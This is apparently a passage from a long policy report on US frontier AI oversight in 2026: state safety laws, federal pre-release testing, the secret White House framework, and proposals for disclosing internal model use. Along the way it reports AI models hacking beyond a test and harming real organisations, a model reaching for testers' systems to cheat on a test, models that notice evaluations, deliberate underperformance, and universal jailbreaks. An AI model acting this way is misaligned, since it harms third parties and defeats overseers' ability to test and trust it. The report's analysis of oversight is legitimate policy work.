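*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the narrowness of the law a mistake after the Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting rule. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the breach led it to ask for a stronger version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom had said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

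A company that fails to follow its own framework, or misleads the public about it, can owe a penalty even if no incident met the reporting rule's definition. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, although nobody had been required to report it.

Most of the practical questions are still open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) singles out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls on California to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. That would mean changing the definition of a reportable incident, since a faster deadline doesn't help with events that companies don't have to report.

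The laws may also face challenges from the federal government and from companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court, and developers could argue that forced publication violates their right to free speech. Under all three states' laws, a developer could meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required audits.

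### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rely on company size much more than the states do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), they argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Coverage would depend on something like a company's total spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

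They argue, in part, that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers can make a model more capable after its main training, or let it work longer on each question, so two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in capability. A company's total spending changes more slowly and is harder to rearrange. A rule based on Anthropic's size would cover all its Claude models, whatever their training compute.

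They also argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves, such as guarding its weights badly, giving an untested model too much freedom internally, or ignoring its own staff. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument, because what mattered was how OpenAI handled the early signs. A rule that applies once a model is released would have come too late, but a supervisor of the whole company could have asked about its test environments at any time. Governments already supervise banks in roughly this way, without approving each loan.

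The approach also spares small firms. A start-up would know it is exempt without having to estimate its compute or test for dangerous abilities.

The main objection to tiers based on company size is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then require another law. Falling costs make this more likely. If training a model with a given ability costs $100 million and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cost falls to about $17 million after one year and less than $3 million after two.

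As with compute thresholds, this problem is somewhat less serious because large developers usually gain a new ability first. Officials who supervise them should have a year or two to fix software or prepare hospitals before small firms catch up. Once thousands of firms can afford the same ability, no reporting rule is likely to reach them all, whether it depends on compute or revenue.

That answer fails if a small firm reaches a dangerous capability first. A company that makes only biological models might do so, because such models need little computing power and large developers may not be working on the same problem. A small laboratory might also discover a much better training method. To cover these cases, a rule based on company size needs a supplement, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities. None of the three states has such a power, and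 New York's office can add to what developers report but cannot change the statute's definition of a large developer. An authority with this power would still need someone to tell it about the model, and the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover only people who work for frontier developers.

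## Washington's pre-release reviews in 2026, with tiers set by secret capability tests

No American state has a right to test frontier models, and no federal statute requires developers to submit them for testing before release. Federal officials test them because the developers have agreed to it. In 2026 the White House added a review for the most capable models, which assigns each one a tier based on its performance in a classified hacking test. That summer the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another, and critics concluded that testing had become a way to require government permission for releases.

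### Testing by agreement

CAISI opened in 2023, under Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI has since renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

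Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers may supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models the public has never seen. Testers check whether a model could help with biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that would be hard to control at scale. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff. It can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, and a company can leave its agreement at any time.

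The public hears little about the results. CAISI used to publish some of them, such as its finding that DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack. But a few days after President Trump signed an order on frontier models in June, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute, which also relies on developers' cooperation, publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, up from minutes in the previous generation of models, according to the UK government's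 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, though several hours would hardly deter a determined attacker.

The institute also tests how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases, but it also found that the models could tell tests from real use, which makes the result less reassuring.

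Government testing can itself cause harm. In one hacking exercise, the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual hacking filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The British government therefore went without some of its most demanding tests for about two months,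 during a summer in which several developers disclosed break-ins by their own models.

### When a model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026 the British institute published new results from its pre-release testing. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

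A model that considers whether it is being tested may still decide that the situation is real, or may behave the same either way, so the figure of 96 per cent doesn't show that the test was worthless. Officials need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and there is little evidence on this. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during its own behavioural tests and found that in 43 per cent of transcripts, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

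The more often harmful models recognise a test and behave well, the less an official learns from a pass. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. If a test catches four out of five models that would do so, and never flags a harmless one, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If most models that would sabotage work recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only one in five, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

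Tests of ability are more reliable, because a model that breaks into a well-defended test network can break into networks, whatever it believes about its surroundings. A failure is less informative, because a model might do badly on purpose. Cheating can also inflate a score. UK AISI describes a British hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. A model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own systems. If it had found the answers there, it would have scored well without doing the task.

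Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they can look for suspicion the model doesn't put into words or change its internal activity during a test. Governments may therefore have to ask developers for more than they did in 2024. The need is also becoming somewhat more urgent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

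### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a secret capability test and a voluntary pre-release review.

Officials test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" through a classified benchmarking process. They must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

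The review has three parts, all optional for the developer. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the release to everyone else. If Heron's developer planned to give it to partners on 1 September and to customers on 15 September, officials could have it from 2 August, and partners would have two weeks to repair their software before the launch. Staff had known about Heron's hacking ability since early June,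 so the developer could have approached the government two months sooner, but the order doesn't require it to.

Section 2 helps officials act on what they learn by creating a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The clearinghouse is close to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it covers only hacking and does not require anyone to report.

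Developers who give the government access are supposed to get protection for their secrets in return. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Its final section says it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on some other law. Biden's reporting rule offered firmer protection, since the Defense Production Act itself restricts what officials may publish.

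Section 3 also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that, to impose one, Trump would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. It expects that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without either.

The order contains no request for documents. A developer that took part fully would let officials test its model but would not have to tell them about its training plans, its internal use of the model or any incidents. So the people testing Heron in August might not know about Heron's break-in of 12 July.

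### Two launches in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone for nineteen days. De Mooy writes that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that the government could cut off their access to a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

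The voluntary review did not yet exist, since officials still had seven weeks to design it. The government instead used a separate power after Anthropic had released Fable 5. A review before release might have spared customers the disruption, if officials had raised the same concerns then.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and gave officials their names. The company said it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

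GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach of Hugging Face that same month. OpenAI's staff had already seen the warning signs in May and June, but nothing on the public record suggests that the officials who cleared GPT-5.6 knew about them. The officials may still have been right to clear it, because the models in the breach ran without the filters that customers' versions have. But they examined the model and approved its launch, apparently without learning how OpenAI was handling a dangerous test of it.

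### The unpublished framework

The White House announced that it had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies may read the final version, and that these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

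Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government gave it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework "very partly". The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

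So outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access its pre-release tests depend on. The European Commission can legally demand access to a model, so a developer might have to either break its promise to the US government or pay an EU fine.

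### The Joint Commitment

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a Joint Commitment with the White House that contained four promises but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence.

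By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

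External auditors could help considerably because they might see how a company responds to its own alerts, which a test of the model can't show. But much depends on the auditors' terms, and the December list has none of the conditions that Illinois sets for its audits, such as independence and guaranteed access. It also doesn't require a company to send its auditor's findings to the government. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

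### Capability as a trigger

A capability trigger is attractive mainly because it measures the danger itself. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, but a hacking test would catch any that hacked well enough. It would also exempt a very large model that was bad at hacking. Officials wouldn't have to revise a capability threshold whenever training became more efficient, though they would need new test tasks as models and defences improved.

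In exchange, officials get less advance notice. Under Biden's rule, they would have learned about Heron in October, four months before its training began, whereas they can't test a model until some version of it exists. Developers can submit a model before it is finished, and officials could test the snapshots that staff save during training, but a snapshot may be much weaker than the final model. Even the final model may gain abilities after the test, when someone connects it to better software or trains it further.

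Scores are also noisy. Suppose the benchmark had 100 independent hacking tasks and a model became covered if it solved at least 60. A model that solves such tasks 65 per cent of the time in the long run would have about a one in eight chance of falling short. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent would usually score between 50 and 70. Officials can reduce the noise with more tasks or repeated runs, but these use up some of the 30 days. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model will solve more tasks with good tools and several attempts than with a single try. People also dispute what to count towards a compute threshold, but a developer that repeats the count should get the same answer.

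A test covers only what its designers thought to include. The NSA would not designate a model as a covered frontier model under the order if it hacked poorly, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. CAISI might still examine that model for biological risks under its own agreement. A hacking benchmark also doesn't show whether a model deceives its developer. The amount of compute used in training is a poor measure of any one danger, but officials can use it to flag a model before anyone knows which danger to look for.

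Keeping the test secret has some advantages. Published tasks can end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memory more than skill. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also aim just below it, or weaken the model during the test and restore it afterwards. But a secret threshold makes planning harder. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Large developers can make a good guess from their own hacking tests, but a smaller company with no contacts at the NSA may be unable to.

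She suggests a compromise modeled on export control. For decades, the American government has published simple figures in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a chip, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. It could likewise name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence, without releasing any test tasks. She would use either compute or capability as a first screen, and add checks on later training, the number of users, incidents, and whether the developer publishes the weights. It would then matter less if a model scored 59 one day and 61 the next, because no single number would decide how closely officials looked at it.

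### The charge of licensing without law

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest version of the charge. Adam Conner wrote both this paper and the Lawfare article, so the two represent one critic's view. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says the export controls on Anthropic showed every developer what the government could do. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request to hold back GPT-5.6 and then waited for clearance. Conner argues that if a company expects punishment for launching without approval, the process is "voluntary" in name only.

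Critics with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that events had proved its writer's earlier prediction that the order would amount to involuntary licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact, but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe launches. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

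The government used an existing legal power, export controls, in Anthropic's case, though it had never used them this way before. It made only a request to OpenAI, without invoking a legal power. OpenAI may have agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but it also does business with the Defense Department and had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Two launches are limited evidence of a system, but they do show that the disclaimer in Section 3 offers developers little protection, since it limits only what that section authorises, not the government's other powers.

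The risk of abuse is clearest in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web. The dispute seems to have affected the testing office, CAISI, too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was its director for four days before the White House pushed him out, reportedly because of his connection to the company. The Center for American Progress nevertheless says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Officials also held back a model from OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with them, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain both actions.

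Officials have published no standard, so outsiders can't check whether the two companies were treated alike. Anthropic went nineteen days without models that customers were already using, while OpenAI's launch was limited for twelve. The difference may reflect the test results, the fact that OpenAI had not yet launched, or favouritism.

Conner also describes abuses that could happen in secret. An administration might name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It might delay one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise worries that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. None of these critics reports that any of this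 has happened.

The choice of partners matters because early access lets a bank or software company repair its systems before its competitors can and learn to use a powerful new model. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access and finds no published criteria for joining them. Smaller firms and independent researchers have little chance of negotiating access.

She proposes mostly procedural changes. Each review would have a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to restrict it. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. At present, nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, or what happens when they end. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.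 Several bills would write some form of approval into law.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The order presents its approach as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation". It directs officials to work with companies, secure government and private systems, and get the best technology to defenders quickly. This is a reasonable answer to a model like Mythos Preview, which according to The Next Web can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The administration finished the framework less than four months after Mythos was announced, while Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule and the European Commission waited two years for its enforcement powers. A voluntary framework is also easy to revise when a test becomes outdated.

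Some secrecy is also unavoidable. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. A hacking test based on real intelligence operations would be useful because it drew on methods the government can't publish. Publishing even the result alone could help an adversary if it showed which American systems a model had broken into and nobody had yet repaired.

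These reasons apply to the tests and their detailed results, but they don't explain why the government won't say how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took, or how it chooses partners. Staff at several competing companies can read the framework, so at least part of it must be safe to share outside government. Britain's institute publishes its findings in general terms and has even described publicly how its own test went wrong.

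The need for speed explains the lack of a public version better in June than in December. Officials had eight weeks to write the framework and may have had no time to prepare a public version, but they have since had four months. A start-up whose new model turns out to be very good at hacking still has no published rule for deciding whether it should call the NSA before launching.

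## Proposals that would reach models before release

A review before launch can still come late, because a company's own staff often use a model for weeks or months before customers get it. Under several proposals from 2026, officials would learn about models during that time, and under one, the government would test them before internal use begins. None is law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have published blueprints for what a law should do, and researchers have written papers on what companies should disclose.

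### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives it as its example of a model used inside a company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A rule triggered by release would not have required Anthropic to tell officials about the model before 7 April.

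Criminals can't misuse an internal model unless they gain access to it, but a thief can steal its weights as soon as they exist, and a model that works on the company's own systems can do damage there. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors. The harm might then reach customers through a later model, even if the company never released the first one.

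Quarterly reports, such as California's summaries of risk from internal use, only partly solve the problem, because a model can be used internally and then released between two reports. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement. Those weeks included 31 March, so a summary filed that day could have mentioned the model a week before the announcement. If the six weeks had run from 1 April to 13 May, the first summary would have been due on 30 June, about seven weeks after the launch. A six-week period that starts on a random date includes the end of a quarter a little less than half the time.

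| Kind of rule | When officials would first have heard of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Report due at release | 7 April |
| Quarterly summary of internal use | 31 March |
| Notice of a material change in automated research, within four business days (ARI) | 2 March, if the change came on 24 February |
| Report after a significant change in internal use (Charnock and colleagues) | Some time soon after 24 February |
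| Government test before internal use (SAFE AI Act) | Before 24 February |

Access at the earliest date would not necessarily have given the government the most useful information. Anthropic's 24-hour review in February missed the model's most concerning behaviour, and a government test at the same point would probably have missed it too, unless the evaluators had stayed involved after staff began using the model for real work.

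### What companies would disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply, and who oversees the work. Their proposal would cover any model that does privileged tasks such as AI research, even if customers can also use it, so reporting would continue after launch. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators such as METR would get the details.

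| Subject | What the public could read | What would stay confidential | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests; broad differences from models on sale | How the company divides its computing power; for a short time, which models are related | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Broad kinds of task, such as coding | Where models work in the training process, and how independently | Shows rivals how the company builds models |
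| Safeguards | General methods of shaping a model's behaviour | Particular filters and monitors, and how staff tried to defeat them | Helps people or models get around them |
| Oversight | Rules for staff and prohibited uses | Which employees have access; details of audits | Reveals sensitive internal arrangements |

The worry that public disclosure would make rivals speed up is separate from the usual concern about trade secrets. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. A confidential filing avoids this, and an official who received filings from several companies could see whether a race had started.

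The paper would let companies decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer, so the line between the public and confidential columns is not firm. A company could still withhold an embarrassing result from the public by calling it sensitive.

For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think would be useful and fairly cheap to answer:

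- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what would it do if it saw them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training software does a human expert review, and how?

In late February, an honest answer to the second question could have alerted officials to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The fourth question would give them a number to track from one report to the next. The authors considered asking how many internal models are running at once and for how long, but gave those questions lower priority.

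Deciding when a change is significant enough to report is hard because internal models change continuously and have no launch date to mark a new version. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Delaney and colleagues, suggest that a company should report when something invalidates its safety case, its written argument that the model is safe to use. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quarter with little added risk might need only a short confirmation. This would save work, but the company would be judging whether its own argument still held. Charnock and colleagues would therefore also require it to record new privileged uses that it believes the old argument covers.

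Maheshwari and colleagues propose one reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice, and they wrote mainly for the safety teams that have to produce the reports. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this is safe. The report could usually concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Companies would send most information about insider threats, such as employees who plan to steal or misuse a model, only to regulators, because a public account of how a company looks for such people would help them avoid detection.

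Both papers' proposals could have some effect without a new law. Companies could voluntarily adopt these lists for their state summaries, and New York's new office might be able to write some of the questions into its rules. Checking the answers would still require access to the company.

### ARI's filings on automated research

ARI's blueprint focuses particularly on one internal use of models, automating AI research. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. The blueprint gives a more detailed plan. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the plan in late October, while a White House task force was working out the government's relationship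 with developers.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives three reasons for treating automated research differently from other risks. First, faster research can speed up the development of every other dangerous ability, perhaps so much that safety standards are out of date before officials finish reviewing them. Second, people oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so a reporting system becomes harder to set up the longer a government waits. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

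The mechanism comes from American securities law. Companies with publicly traded shares file results every quarter and report certain major events within four business days. Under the blueprint, AI developers would do the same for automated research. For each of four categories of research, their quarterly filings would give auditable measures, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI working autonomously. Companies could supplement these measures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced. If automation changed materially between filings, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change.

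The filings would also describe human oversight. Supervisors would need to be able to intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and have the information and resources to check that it is safe. The volume and speed of the work would have to leave them time for a real assessment. Review procedures would have to give people material control over decisions the AI makes on its own. A company that lets hundreds of agents work overnight might struggle to meet these requirements.

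Almost all of this information would stay confidential. The public would get only summaries from the safety, evaluation and oversight category and a yearly government report combining data from all the companies. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. Officials could still use a filing to tighten a company's reporting duties or to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.

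The rules would apply to developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a company that has not yet sold anything. The hypothetical start-up with $5 billion from investors, which has few obligations under the state laws, would probably have to submit full filings here. But a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 would not have to file, no matter how much of its research is done by AI. A covered developer's filings would cover all of its research, including work by its smaller models. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

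A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would work through CAISI's testing agreements. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods used to produce them. Before deployment, CAISI would also test directly whether a model can do AI research on its own. Asking for the methods is sensible because two companies could count "work without human review" very differently. But officials would have to know when to ask for this information, whereas ARI's filings would arrive without a request.

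### How accurate figures could mislead

Suppose Heron's developer files two of these quarterly reports, one before Heron has done much work and one after a full summer of internal use. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows are extra figures the developer chose to add.

| Entry | Quarter ending 30 June | Quarter ending 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing power used by AI working autonomously | 20% | 35% |
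| Pieces of work the AI produces each week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of that work a person examines | 20% | 20% |
| Research tasks the AI finishes without help | 74% | 60% |
| Staff's estimate of how much faster they work | 2 times | 4 times |

The unchanged share in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because 20 per cent of the work was 200 pieces a week in June and 2,000 in September. If the same five people do the checking in a combined 200 hours a week, their time for each piece has fallen from an hour to six minutes. ARI's requirement that reviewers have time for a real assessment would catch this, provided that the developer reported the number of reviewers and officials calculated the time per piece.

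The AI could have improved even though its overall rate fell from 74 to 60 per cent. Suppose that in June nine tasks in ten were routine and the rest were hard. The AI finished 80 per cent of the routine tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones, or 74 per cent overall. By September it finished 90 per cent of routine tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, but staff trusted it more and gave it equal numbers of each, so the overall rate fell to 60 per cent. Officials would need separate figures for routine and hard tasks to see that the AI had improved at both.

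The first row has a similar weakness. If the developer also doubled its total research computing power over the summer, autonomous AI used three and a half times as much computing power as before, although its share rose by only three quarters. A developer that found a way to run its agents with less computing power might report a falling share while the agents did more work.

Estimates of speed are harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its staff had a mean productivity uplift of four times from using Mythos Preview. If AI made a researcher four times as fast at half of her work, and she spent the other half waiting for experiments, she would finish all of it about 1.6 times as fast. An official would therefore be badly wrong to treat the fourfold uplift as the rate at which the company's models were improving.

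The filings would still have some use despite these problems. An official who had the June report would know what to ask in October, and the blueprint would let the regulator examine the underlying records or send an accredited verifier to do it. Common definitions would also help, because companies could otherwise choose definitions that make them look better.

### Three plans in Congress

The oldest of the three plans in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a shorter bill called the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Reps.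 Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

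| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside each company |
| Does a developer need approval to release a model? | No | Yes | No, but the model must meet federal standards |
| What officials could do | Block dangerous models | Refuse approval | Block a release, issue emergency halts, limit how fast capabilities grow |

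The first version of the FRONTIER Act set tiers by the size of the developer. Its duties included model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June draft had set revenue thresholds. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that only companies with more than $50 million in revenue counted as frontier developers, and those above $500 million had to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The start-up with no revenue would have had no duties under that draft, although all three states would require it to report incidents.

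FPF notes that the June draft's definition of a reportable incident did not require anyone to have suffered actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The states' definitions require actual harm but include such deception. A good definition would include both deception and incidents in which no one was harmed.

The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, a power that Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed. In return, the bill would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision dropped that trade. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials could therefore learn from an audit that a company's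 precautions were poor even if the company had broken no federal safety standard.

Of the three proposals, only the MONITOR Act would routinely require permission to release a model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. A statute could at least give developers published criteria and a way to appeal. But requiring approval for release doesn't control what a company does with the model beforehand. If approval were hard to get, a company might use its best model only internally for longer, and officials would see less of it.

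In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them. A monitor inside a company would notice a new internal model even if nobody had applied to release it.

### Testing before a company's own staff use a model

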